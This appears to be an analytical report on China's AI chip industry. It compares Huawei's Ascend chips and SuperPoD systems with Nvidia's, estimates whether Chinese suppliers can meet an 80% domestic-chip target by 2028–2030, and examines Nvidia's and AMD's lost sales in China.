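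Memory size determines how many chips a model needs. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it needs at least six 910Cs or three 960DTs. The remaining memory holds data about each user's conversation, so chips with more memory can serve more people at once. Training needs several times as much memory per parameter because the chips also store corrections to the parameters and running averages of those corrections.

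Link speed matters when a model is split across several chips, as it almost always is in training and increasingly is in inference. Power use affects the electricity bill and how many chips a building can run.

On paper, the 950DT is clearly better than the H20, with more than three times the speed and the same memory bandwidth, but it has half the speed of the H200. Its 8-bit speed is also lower than the older 910C's, because Huawei made the new chip's dies much smaller. The main improvements are in memory, links and 4-bit arithmetic.

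The 960DT should match the H200's speed and have twice its memory and bandwidth, about three years after the H200 came out. Huawei plans to launch a companion chip, the 960PR, in the third quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). It is supposed to reach 8 PFLOPS with 4-bit numbers, twice the 960DT's speed. These are announced figures for unreleased chips, and Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, cautions that some have yet to be confirmed by a datasheet.

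Nvidia's chips are improving quickly too. The B300 is five times as fast as the 950DT at 8 bits and more than seven times as fast at 4 bits, where it reaches about 15 PFLOPS. Huawei's Xu boasted in 2025 that a system with 8,192 950DTs would have 56.8 times as many chips as Nvidia's first system built on its next-generation Rubin chips, and 6.7 times the computing power. That would make each Nvidia GPU about 8.5 times as fast as a 950DT. Nvidia was counting each die as a GPU at the time, so a complete two-die Rubin chip would be about 17 times as fast.

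### Joining many chips into one system

Huawei tries to make up for the speed gap by connecting far more chips. Its SuperPoD is a group of cabinets whose chips exchange data almost as quickly as chips in the same server. The first large version has 384 Ascend 910Cs, and Huawei's cloud business rents it out as CloudMatrix 384.

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system works. Each server has eight AI chips and four ordinary processors, and 48 servers fill 12 racks. Another four racks contain only switches, which have enough capacity for every server to send data at full speed at once. Moving data between servers rather than within one reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than a microsecond of delay.

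This design suits "mixture-of-experts" models such as DeepSeek-R1, in which each expert is a part of the model that handles only some of the words. In a typical layer, DeepSeek-R1 uses eight of 256 experts for each word, plus one that it always uses. Zuo and colleagues spread the experts over 320 dies, one per die. Each word then has to travel to the right dies and back in every layer, which would take too long on a slow network.

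By September 2026, Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 SuperPoDs with 910C chips, up from about 300 a year earlier, and systems with 950 chips had entered commercial use, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Other Chinese companies are also building large systems, including Sugon and Lenovo, which showed theirs at a conference in July, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026).

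Much of the progress between generations comes from adding chips. Xu expected the 8,192-chip system to train models 17 times as fast as the 384-chip one, but it has 21 times as many chips, so each 950DT would do about 20% less training work than a 910C. For inference, where the 950DT can use 4-bit numbers, Xu's forecast implies about 24% more work per chip.

Huawei has since scaled down its plans for the next system. In 2025, Xu announced a SuperPoD with up to 15,488 Ascend 960s for late 2027. The version Huawei presented in September 2026 has at most 4,096, though the air-cooled model should arrive earlier, in the second quarter of 2027 (李, 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*). The 4,096-chip system would match the 950 system's 8 EFLOPS at 8 bits with half as many chips. Customers who need more can connect several SuperPoDs over a slower network, up to 512,000 chips in the largest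 configuration Huawei described in detail.

### What the extra chips cost in power

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a CloudMatrix 384 consumes about 559 kilowatts, and that Nvidia's NVL72, with 72 Blackwell GPUs in one rack, consumes about 145. At 16-bit precision, the Huawei system provides 300 PFLOPS and the Nvidia system about 180. Since 300 PFLOPS is 300,000 trillion operations a second, computing per watt is:

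CloudMatrix 384: 300,000 ÷ 559,000 = 0.54 trillion operations a second per watt

NVL72: 180,000 ÷ 145,000 = 1.24 trillion operations a second per watt

Huawei's system therefore needs 2.3 times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same theoretical computing power. For 1 EFLOPS, Huawei's would draw about 1.9 megawatts and Nvidia's about 0.8.

In China, the extra electricity costs little compared with the chips. Running the extra 1.1 megawatts all year would cost about 3.2 million yuan at Inner Mongolia's green electricity price of about 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour. That is about 4% of the price of the 1,280 Ascend 910Cs needed for 1 EFLOPS, which would cost roughly 80 million yuan at Huawei's average chip price in 2025. Finding enough power and cooling at one site for a very large cluster may be a bigger problem.

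The network linking the chips uses a lot of power. In the 960 SuperPoD, Huawei replaced 40,000 conventional optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light, with 5,500 units that sit much closer to the chips. TechNode reports that this saves more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per AI chip. The total saving is almost as much as a whole CloudMatrix 384 consumes. It should narrow the efficiency gap, but Huawei's announcements don't include the system's total power consumption.

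### CUDA and CANN

Most AI developers use a framework such as PyTorch and rarely write code directly in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. A single line of PyTorch can multiply two large tables of numbers by calling a kernel, a small program that somebody has already tuned for the GPU. Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, so developers have had almost two decades to write kernels, find bugs and learn the system.

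Huawei's alternative is CANN, short for Compute Architecture for Neural Networks. It has similar layers: a driver that controls the chip, a runtime that manages memory and schedules work, and libraries of ready-made kernels. Another component analyzes the model's whole sequence of calculations and combines steps where it can, so the chip accesses memory less often.

To move a model from Nvidia chips to Huawei's, an engineer usually starts with Huawei's PyTorch adapter, which sends standard operations to CANN. A model that uses only these operations may run with few changes. Custom CUDA kernels are harder to move because someone has to rewrite them in Ascend C, Huawei's kernel language, or in a language such as Triton that works on both types of chip. The engineer then checks that the model's outputs still match, since rounding differences can add up, and adjusts how the model is divided among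 the chips. This tuning can take longer than getting the model to run.

Getting DeepSeek-R1 to run on the 910C took Zuo and colleagues much more than installing an adapter, although they call the process "almost friction-free" for existing workloads. DeepSeek's model uses FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that the 910C doesn't support. The engineers converted it to 8-bit integers, which cover a narrower range of values. To keep a few extreme values from reducing the precision of the rest, they transformed the numbers beforehand, chose separate limits for different blocks of parameters, and added small corrections. They also wrote special kernels for the arithmetic and for sending words between experts.

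The 950 series should make this easier. It supports FP8 directly and lets programmers use SIMT, a way of writing parallel code that CUDA programmers already know. Huawei also says it has made CANN fully open source, which lets outside developers fix problems without waiting for the company.

The number of people doing so is still small. According to 李, a little over 5,000 developers are active in the CANN community each month, and 61% of developers come from outside Huawei, the first time outsiders have been the majority. Nvidia counts millions of CUDA developers, though its count is not limited to those active in the past month. A large company such as DeepSeek can afford engineers to write the missing kernels, but a hospital or a city government, the sort of customer the state carriers might attract, would need somebody else to write them.

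### Running models

The most detailed evidence on inference comes from tests by Zuo and colleagues, who work for Huawei and the cloud company SiliconFlow. They ran DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of the chips in a CloudMatrix 384, using 96 for prefill and 160 for decoding, and compared their results with published figures for Nvidia's H100 and H800.

| System | Prefill (tokens per second per chip) | Decoding (tokens per second per chip) |
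|---|---|---|
| Huawei 910C | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| Nvidia H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| Nvidia H800, DeepSeek's performance test | 7,839 | 2,325 |
| Nvidia H100, SGLang software | 6,288 | 2,172 |

The 910C was 10% behind the H100 in prefill and 11% behind in decoding. It was further behind the H800's result in DeepSeek's test, although that test may have spread the work almost perfectly among the model's experts. Zuo and colleagues project that the 910C would process 6,688 tokens a second in prefill if the work were perfectly balanced.

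They emphasize another measure more, output per unit of theoretical arithmetic speed. The 910C ranks first by this measure in decoding, but its measured prefill result is about 5% below the H800's in DeepSeek's test, and only the projected figure puts it ahead. The measure is fair for prefill but favors the chip in decoding, which depends more on memory. Per unit of memory bandwidth, the 910C's decoding output was about 6% lower than the H100's and 13% lower than the H800's in DeepSeek's test. The H100 and H800 tests also handled more requests at once, 128 against 96 for the 910C, which tends to raise output.

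The comparison has other weaknesses. Nobody ran the Huawei and Nvidia systems side by side with the same software and requests. The model also predicted an extra token at each step to speed up decoding, and Zuo and colleagues assumed that 70% of these predictions would be correct. The H100 test simulated this technique too.

Converting the model to integers did little harm to its scores, which stayed within about two percentage points of those of DeepSeek's official service on all 16 benchmarks. Speed for each user was a bigger limitation. When Zuo and colleagues required a token every 15 milliseconds instead of every 50, output per chip dropped from 1,943 to 538 tokens a second. Nvidia's chips face the same trade-off, but the tests don't show whether they would lose as much.

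Independent tests of Huawei's newer chips are scarce, so customers' decisions are useful evidence. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is half the number Epoch AI estimated Huawei would make in 2026. The plan doesn't show that DeepSeek prefers Huawei's chips, because it cannot freely buy Nvidia's best ones. But DeepSeek is unlikely to build a data center that large around chips that can't run its models reliably.

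Chinese chips are good enough at inference for most of what the draft plan's data centers would do. They need more electricity and engineering work than Nvidia's newest chips, and they may cost more per answer. A bank or city government using an AI model through a Chinese data center would probably not notice which company designed the chips.

### Ordinary training

Hardware failures disrupt training more than inference. If an inference server fails, a cloud company can send its users to another one. In training, thousands of chips work on the same step, and one failure can stop them all until engineers restart from a saved copy of the model. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 6,000 chips has a failure about every seven hours, and a cluster of 100,000 has one about every 26 minutes.

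Huawei has trained large models on its own chips. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a Huawei mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, of which it uses 39 billion for each token. Huawei trained it on about 6,000 Ascend chips and reports a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of 30%, meaning that the arithmetic needed for training was 30% of what the chips could theoretically have done in the same time. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100s, but high utilisation is easier to reach with that model because it doesn't use a mixture of experts.

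Tuning for the hardware matters a great deal. In *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), Huawei's engineers report that their optimisations raised utilisation by a relative 35%, equivalent to a rise from 20% to 27%. Because this model was smaller, they could also spread its experts over groups of only two chips, which reduced traffic between chips. Huawei designs both the chips and the CANN software, so an outside company would probably find it harder to get the same results.

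The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train the successor to its R1 model on Huawei's Ascend chips after Chinese officials encouraged it to. Huawei sent a team of engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. People in the industry told the newspaper that Chinese chips were less stable than Nvidia's, had slower links between chips and came with worse software.

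The report relied on unnamed sources, and both the chips and CANN have improved since. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek has also released a model tailored to Huawei's chips, though a model can be tailored to run on a chip even if little of its training was done on it.

Some outside companies have had more success. China Telecom, which would run many of the data centers in the draft plan, said in 2024 that it had trained a model with a trillion parameters entirely on domestic chips. Chinese chips are therefore a realistic option for adapting existing models, and for training new ones on thousands of chips, if the customer has skilled engineers or help from the supplier. Such a customer should still expect more delays than with Nvidia's chips.

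### The largest training runs

Huawei's rotating chairman, Wang Tao, said in September 2026 that clusters of 100,000 chips would soon be standard for training the best models. 李 reports that Huawei claims its UnifiedBus network raises utilisation from 20% to 35% at that size. If so, a cluster would do 75% more useful work with the same number of chips. The claim needs a public training run to support it, especially since 35% is more than Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra MoE on a cluster less than a tenth of the size.

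Reliability is another reason for caution. Huawei expects each 960 SuperPoD to be available 99.8% of the time. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need 25 of them. If they failed independently, all 25 would be working at once only about 95% of the time. Each stoppage would also erase the work done since the last save.

China does have one domestic cluster of this size, the Sugon 8000 (also called Dawning 8000) in Zhengzhou. It uses chips from Hygon and other Chinese designers, not Huawei's Ascends, according to 今日热点网's *曙光8000正式落成，国产AI基础设施正式迈入十万卡时代* (2026). The builders say they developed all the technology in China, but that claim is about design and doesn't show where the dies and memory were made.

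The cluster was full in its first week and handled an average of 150,000 jobs a day, according to Alwihda Info's *China Activates Its First Fully Domestic 100,000-Card AI Supercluster* (2026), a reprint from the People's Daily. If all 100,000 chips were busy, the average job took only 16 chip-hours, or two hours on an eight-chip server. By comparison, a training run that used the whole cluster for 60 days would take 144 million chip-hours.

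Larger jobs have followed. By July, more than 70 applications had run on 10,000 chips at once. By October, more than 20 had run on the full system, according to *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (Wang and Ma, 2026). This is good evidence that the network and cooling work at full size. But the ten results Sugon presented that month were in scientific fields such as weather, crop breeding and astronomy. In many simulations, each chip exchanges data mainly with a few neighbours, whereas in AI training all the chips have to pool their corrections to the model repeatedly for weeks.

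Leading Chinese AI companies still seem to prefer Nvidia chips for training. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that DeepSeek and its competitors trained their models largely on Nvidia chips but used more domestic chips to run them. Li (2026) made the same distinction in July in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

A network built mostly from domestic chips could therefore run AI models for much of China before it could reliably train the best ones. The Huawei system most likely to change this, the 960 SuperPoD, goes on sale in the second quarter of 2027. Customers will then need months to install enough of them and train a large model, so convincing evidence that the system can reliably train the best models is unlikely before late 2027.

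## Is there enough supply to reach 80 percent?

Chinese suppliers could probably provide 80% of the AI chips for the draft plan's own data centers by 2028, because Beijing can keep foreign chips out and give state buyers priority. Supplying 80% of the AI chips that buyers across China want to install is much harder, and Chinese factories probably can't do it before 2028.

### How many chips does the 2030 target require?

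China's intelligent computing capacity was 1,882 EFLOPS in March 2026 and 2,185 in June. MIIT wants 9,800 by 2030, so the country has to add 7,615 EFLOPS. Huawei's Ascend 910C does about 0.8 PFLOPS with 16-bit numbers. In chips of that speed, the gap is:

7,615,000 PFLOPS ÷ 0.8 PFLOPS = 9.5 million chips

That is about 2.1 million chips a year over the four and a half years to the end of 2030. The result depends heavily on three assumptions: that MIIT measures computing power at 16-bit precision, that no old chips go out of service, and that new chips are as fast as the 910C.

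| Assumption | Chips needed | Chips per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 PFLOPS per chip, nothing retired, 16-bit target | 9.5 million | 2.1 million |
| Same, but everything installed before 2026 is retired | 11.5 million | 2.6 million |
| Same, but MIIT's target is at 8-bit precision | 3.4 million | 0.8 million |
| 0.5 PFLOPS per chip (about an Ascend 950) | 15.2 million | 3.4 million |
| 1 PFLOPS per chip (about an Ascend 960) | 7.6 million | 1.7 million |

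The figures for the Ascend 950 and 960 assume that the chips are half as fast at 16 bits as at 8. On that basis, Huawei's main chip of 2026 is slower than the 910C, so 2.1 million chips a year is too low for now. It may be too high by 2028, when most new chips should be faster. The most important factor is precision, which MIIT's published target doesn't specify. The target is probably at 16 bits, because the June figure is, and switching to 8 bits would make it much easier to meet.

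Even at 16 bits, the target isn't very ambitious. It requires growth of about 40% a year, while capacity grew by 177% in the year to June, according to Xinhua.

### Does the arithmetic fit last year's growth?

Growth of 177% means that capacity was about 789 EFLOPS in June 2025 and that China added roughly 1,396 EFLOPS over the next year, equal to 1.7 million chips of 0.8 PFLOPS each. But companies seem to have received far more chips than that. About 4 million AI chips reached the Chinese market in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. The research firm IDC counted another 2.008 million in the first half of 2026, according to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). If shipments were fairly even through 2025, around 4 million chips reached the market in the year to June 2026.

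Most of the difference probably comes from slow chips. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), citing IDC data, reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in the first half of 2026, down 44% from a year earlier. Together with the 2025 total, this implies that Nvidia shipped about 1.7 million chips in the year to June. If they were all H20s, which do only about 0.15 PFLOPS at 16 bits, they added about 250 EFLOPS. The other 2.3 million chips would then have averaged 0.5 PFLOPS, which is quite plausible for a mix of Huawei's chips and weaker ones.

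IDC does not say which Nvidia products it counted, or whether they include the much faster B200 and B300. The 678,000 chips from the first half of 2026 can't all have been fast chips in working data centers that officials had counted. At the H200's speed of about 1 PFLOPS each, they would have added more than the 595 EFLOPS that China reported for all chips in those six months.

Officials also seem to count new data centers late and in batches. China Daily reported that capacity in March 2026 was 2.5 times its level a year earlier, which puts March 2025 at about 753 EFLOPS. Capacity then rose by only about 36 EFLOPS in the three months to June 2025, and by about 800 EFLOPS in the next six months. Chip deliveries can't have changed that abruptly. Officials may have started counting sites that were already running, in which case the 177% overstates how much China built that year.

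### How much can Chinese designers supply?

China has to add about 1,690 EFLOPS a year to meet MIIT's target, and 80% of that is about 1,350. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 430,000 Ascend 910Cs and 1.07 million 950-series chips in 2026, which comes to roughly 880 EFLOPS at 16 bits. It also estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese output, so the national total would be about 1,100 EFLOPS, or 65% of the 1,690 needed each year.

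The estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips may be optimistic. IDC counted 572,000 in the first half of the year, so Huawei would have to ship over 60% more in the second half to reach it.

The table extends the calculation with the HBM supplies expected for 2027 and 2028. It assumes that Huawei keeps making 750,000 Ascend 950PRs a year, which don't need HBM, and that other designers grow at the same rate as Huawei.

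| Year | Huawei's chips with HBM | Output of all Chinese designers | Share of the 1,690 EFLOPS needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 430,000 Ascend 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs | 1,100 EFLOPS | 65% |
| 2027 | 900,000 Ascend 950DTs | 1,030 EFLOPS | 61% |
| 2028 | 740,000 Ascend 960DTs | 1,390 EFLOPS | 82% |

Output barely changes in 2027 because Huawei will have used up its foreign memory, and the 950DT does less 16-bit arithmetic than the 910C it replaces. Huawei could still reach the 80% level that year by making about 1.3 million 950PRs instead of 750,000, if it can get the wafers. The 2028 figure depends on the memory maker CXMT expanding as quickly as forecast, and CXMT is already behind schedule.

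Other designers could grow faster than Huawei. Alibaba's T-Head plans to start mass-producing a chip in early 2027 with three times the performance of its current M890, and another new chip in 2028, according to Junxi's *阿里腾讯百度齐交底，国产AI芯片不藏了* (2026). But the US rule of November 2026 has made manufacturing harder for designers that relied on foreign foundries. TSMC has suspended some of their advanced orders and is steering them towards much older processes, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Those designers now have to wait for capacity at SMIC.

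The draft plan's budget could buy more chips than Huawei can make. If the state spent half of the 2 trillion yuan on chips, that would be 200 billion yuan a year. At $8,000 each, the average price implied by Huawei's revenue forecast, that would buy about 3.7 million Huawei chips a year, nearly two and a half times the estimated output for 2026. Even a quarter of the budget would be enough to buy everything Huawei makes.

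### Who else wants the chips?

DeepSeek's plan to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia could alone take up a large part of Huawei's output of its best chips, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg report. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek bets on 160000 Huawei chips to power AI push* repeats Bloomberg's warning that memory shortages could limit 950DT production to the low hundreds of thousands this year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 320,000. *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (Сизов, 2026) attributes the claim about limited production to a single source. Huawei also has other customers and wants to export small quantities, so filling DeepSeek's order could take more than a year.

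DeepSeek's reported order of 160,000 Huawei chips would use only part of the planned site's capacity. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, the site would have a capacity of about one gigawatt and could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. If each chip and its share of the networking used as much power as in Huawei's 910C system, the order would need about 230 megawatts before cooling, and a full gigawatt would supply nearly 700,000 chips. DeepSeek has not confirmed the site or the order, and nobody has reported a signed contract. DeepSeek is also said to be developing its own inference chip with SMIC, which would make it less dependent on Huawei, but it would still need SMIC's wafers.

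The big internet companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent placed bulk orders for hundreds of thousands of Huawei's new chips before DeepSeek released its V4 model in April, according to Liu in *DeepSeek’s New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei*. Smaller companies want domestic chips too. Meituan, best known for food delivery, said in June that it had trained a model on 50,000 of them.

American rules then pushed more buyers towards Chinese suppliers. On December 2, four people told Reuters that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic chips, after Washington restricted the renting of computing power abroad. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and might move as much as half of that. At $8,000 a chip, 15 billion yuan would buy about 280,000 chips from Huawei, though some of the money would go to related hardware.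 Alibaba had planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware abroad and is moving some of that money to T-Head. ByteDance is spending more on its own chips while still buying from Huawei and Cambricon.

Chips in Malaysia or Singapore never counted towards China's domestic share, so losing access to them does not raise it. But the companies that used those chips must now run their work elsewhere, and for at least some of it they will compete with the state carriers for chips in China.

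The companies had not settled their budgets by early December because they were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. The sources also told Reuters that Chinese factories could not keep up with demand, and three of them expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centers. Tencent's capital spending reached 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, according to Junxi, but one of Reuters' sources expects it to fall next year.

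If the companies spend less because they can't get enough chips, that will relieve some of the pressure on Huawei but won't improve China's supply.

### Why do the forecasts disagree?

Analysts disagree on the domestic share even for past years. Shipment figures in Tom's Hardware put Nvidia and AMD at a combined 59% for 2025, which leaves about 41% for Chinese chips. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) cites a TrendForce figure of only 34% for foreign suppliers that year.

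| Period | Domestic share | Who made the estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 41% | Guancha, a Chinese news site | AI chips shipped |
| 2025 | 66% | TrendForce | AI server market |
| First half of 2026 | 47% to 66% | IDC | Data center AI chips shipped |
| 2026 | 79% | TrendForce, June 2026 | AI server market |
| 2026 | At most 92% | Bernstein, early 2026 | AI chip market, from a forecast of 8% for Nvidia |
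| Not specified | 90% | TrendForce, August 2026 | Chinese AI chip market, probably high-end chips |
| 2030 | 76% | Unnamed | Share of demand that Chinese suppliers can meet |

IDC's figure is a range because smaller Chinese designers and AMD share the 19% left after the named Chinese companies (47%) and Nvidia (34%). If AMD kept its 2025 share of 4%, the Chinese share was about 62%. This is consistent with Li's July report that domestic chips had passed 50%. The share could well be lower when measured by spending, and Junxi puts it at 46% of purchasing budgets, up from 30%.

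Unofficial imports probably explain much of the disagreement. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in May that the company's market share in China was zero, because it had officially shipped no new AI chips there that year. IDC still counted 678,000 Nvidia chips. An analyst who includes only official sales will get a much higher domestic share than one who also tries to count smuggled chips and old stock.

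TrendForce's 90% is hard to reconcile with IDC's count. TrendForce expects shipments of high-end Chinese chips to grow by more than 83% in 2026. If shipments of all Chinese chips, roughly 1.64 million in 2025, grew at that rate, they would reach about 3 million. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in the first half, so the Chinese share would be only about 82% even if no foreign chips arrived after June. TrendForce may be counting a narrower group of chips or looking beyond 2026. Its June forecast of 79% for this year, which includes chips that internet companies design for their own use, is easier to believe.

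The 76% forecast for 2030 measures something different from these higher numbers. Tom's Hardware, which does not name the forecaster, describes it as the share of China's AI chip demand that domestic suppliers will cover, in a market worth $67 billion. If customers want 100 chips but can buy only 76 from Chinese companies and four from foreign ones, Chinese suppliers meet 76% of demand but have 95% of sales, and demand for 20 chips goes unmet. The forecasts of 76% and 90% could therefore both be right if supply falls short of demand.

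### Growth or scarcity?

China can reach 80% by making more chips or by importing fewer. By IDC's figures, and taking AMD's share as 4%, the country received about 1.25 million Chinese chips and 760,000 foreign ones in the first half of 2026. If imports stayed the same, Chinese companies would have to supply about 3 million chips in six months to reach 80%, for a total of 3.8 million. If Chinese output stayed the same, imports would have to fall to about 310,000, and the total would be less than 1.6 million, well under half as many.

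So far, the domestic share of chip shipments in China has risen while the total has stayed roughly flat. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped about 265,000 more. Other Chinese companies also sold more. Shipments from all suppliers came to 2 million, about half of the 4 million for all of 2025.

IDC expects total shipments to grow by 19% for all of 2026, so the second half may look better. But Reuters' sources expect slower spending in 2027, which suggests that scarcity will account for much of any further rise.

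IDC forecasts that inference will make up more than 70% of China's demand for AI computing by 2027. If companies ran all their inference on domestic chips but kept training on Nvidia's, the domestic share would be only a little above 70%. To reach 80% without cutting total computing, they would also have to move a fair amount of training to domestic chips.

### When could China meet the target?

The draft plan's sites could meet the 80% target by 2028 if it applies only to new purchases. The reported ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centers would by itself take these sites above 80%, however few chips Huawei makes. Supply would determine how full the data centers are. The budget could pay for more chips than Huawei makes, so Beijing would have to choose between leaving racks empty and diverting chips from companies such as DeepSeek and Tencent.

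Chinese suppliers could reach 80% of new purchases nationwide by 2028, but only if CXMT expands its HBM production on schedule, Huawei delivers the Ascend 960 in large numbers, and total growth stays near MIIT's pace. If private companies want to build much faster than that, Chinese suppliers will fall short of 80% of demand, though they could still have 80% of sales if few imports get through. Reaching the target for new purchases by 2030 looks likely, since Chinese factories will have had two more years to expand.

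If the 80% target applied to every chip connected to the network, China could not meet it by the end of 2028. If 40% of the computing power installed in June 2026 was domestic, in line with 2025 shipments, then at MIIT's pace all the computing power added through the end of 2028 would have to be domestic just to bring the total to about 80%. Chinese designers could supply only about 70% of that added power. To reach 80% of the installed total by the end of 2030, Chinese chips would have to provide more than 90% of the computing power added from now on.

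China would miss the 80% target for new purchases if domestic output stalled and Beijing allowed imports to fill the gap. If Chinese companies kept supplying 1,100 EFLOPS a year and foreign chips provided the other 590, the domestic share would stay at 65%. Beijing could raise the share above 80% by blocking more imports, as it did with the H200, but it would then miss its goal for total capacity.

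## What would Nvidia and AMD lose?

Nvidia and AMD had lost most of their AI chip sales in China before Bloomberg reported the draft plan. The plan's data centers could buy perhaps $6 billion of foreign AI chips a year, less than 2% of Nvidia's revenue, and may well buy none. The bigger risk for both companies is that guaranteed orders in China help Huawei compete with them abroad.

### Sales and charges before June 2026

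Nvidia's sales in China tripled between 2022 and 2024, but its sales elsewhere grew faster. The figures in the table come from the two companies' annual reports. They include sales in Hong Kong and cover all products, including gaming cards and PC processors. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so its "2024" ended in January 2025.

| Year | Nvidia's revenue from China | Share of Nvidia's total | AMD's revenue from China | Share of AMD's total |
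|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $5.8 billion | 21% | $5.2 billion | 22% |
| 2023 | $10.3 billion | 17% | $3.4 billion | 15% |
| 2024 | $17.1 billion | 13% | $6.2 billion | 24% |

The biggest single loss came in April 2025, when Washington began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, and said it could not deliver another $2.5 billion. It took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed. It estimated lost sales of about $8 billion for the following quarter. Including the lost sales, the pace of those two quarters would have brought in about $30 billion a year.

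Washington allowed H20 sales again that summer, but few orders followed. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Posts Record Q3 on Blackwell Ultra, Eyes Strong Q4*. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, blamed geopolitics and growing Chinese competition. Almost seven months before Bloomberg's article, Nvidia described its data center chip sales to China as close to nil and expected no change in the next quarter, as Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reports.

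AMD's equivalent of the H20 is the MI308. AMD took a charge of about $800 million for it in the second quarter of 2025 and expected the licence requirement to cost it about $1.5 billion in sales that year. Some business returned in the fourth quarter, when AMD sold about $390 million of MI308s in China and reversed about $360 million of earlier charges because it could now sell chips it had written off. In February 2026, it forecast another $100 million in sales for the first quarter. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said the company was not counting on anything beyond that because the situation was changing quickly.

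### The H200's short return

Nvidia's licensed sales to China recovered slightly in the summer of 2026, after Beijing let some companies buy H200s. A US official said in mid-July that deliveries had begun in very small numbers, according to Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026). Kress told analysts in August that these chips had brought in less than 1% of data center revenue, according to iFeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). Nvidia (2026) reported $89.0 billion in data center revenue for the quarter, so H200 sales to China were less than $890 million.

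| Quarter ending | Nvidia's official data center chip sales to China |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | $4.6 billion (H20 only) |
| July 2025 | No H20 sales |
| October 2025 | About $50 million (H20 only) |
| January 2026 | Close to nil (forecast) |
| April 2026 | No new AI chips shipped, according to Jensen Huang |
| July 2026 | Less than $890 million (H200) |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion |
| January 2027 | Nothing (forecast) |

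The $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 25 came from licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, according to AsiaOne. It was about 2% of Nvidia's revenue. The company's August forecast had left out Chinese data center sales, iFeng reports. Total revenue beat analysts' estimates by about $6.7 billion, based on figures in Wheatley (2026), *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, so sales to China account for more than a third of that excess.

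Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the quarter to January 2027. It again assumes no data center computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That assumption looks safer than it did in August, because Nvidia has since stopped these shipments, and Kress did not say whether it would resume them.

Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) interprets Nvidia's halt of H200 sales to China as a sign that its new management was more cautious about the country than Huang. But Huang, who resigned as chief executive on November 12, was brought back by the board on November 22, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026). If his temporary replacements chose to halt sales, he could reverse that decision, provided both governments let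 him.

Nvidia's figures also cast doubt on the report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November. At an assumed $25,000 each, those chips would cost $15 billion, while $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000. The reported number may be far too high, Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the chips as sold, or the chips may have reached Hong Kong through unofficial sellers.

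### Sales to the plan's own data centers

Bloomberg does not say how much of the 2 trillion yuan would go on AI chips. If chips took half, and foreign suppliers could provide 20% of them by value, foreign sales would be:

$295 billion × 50% × 20% ÷ 5 years = $5.9 billion a year

If chips took 30% of the money, the result would be $3.5 billion a year, and at 70% it would be $8.3 billion. Nvidia's quarterly results add up to about $362 billion for the year to October 2026, so the highest figure is only 2.3% of its revenue. The middle figure is 1.6% of its revenue and about a fifth of what the H20 would have brought in each year without the 2025 licence requirement.

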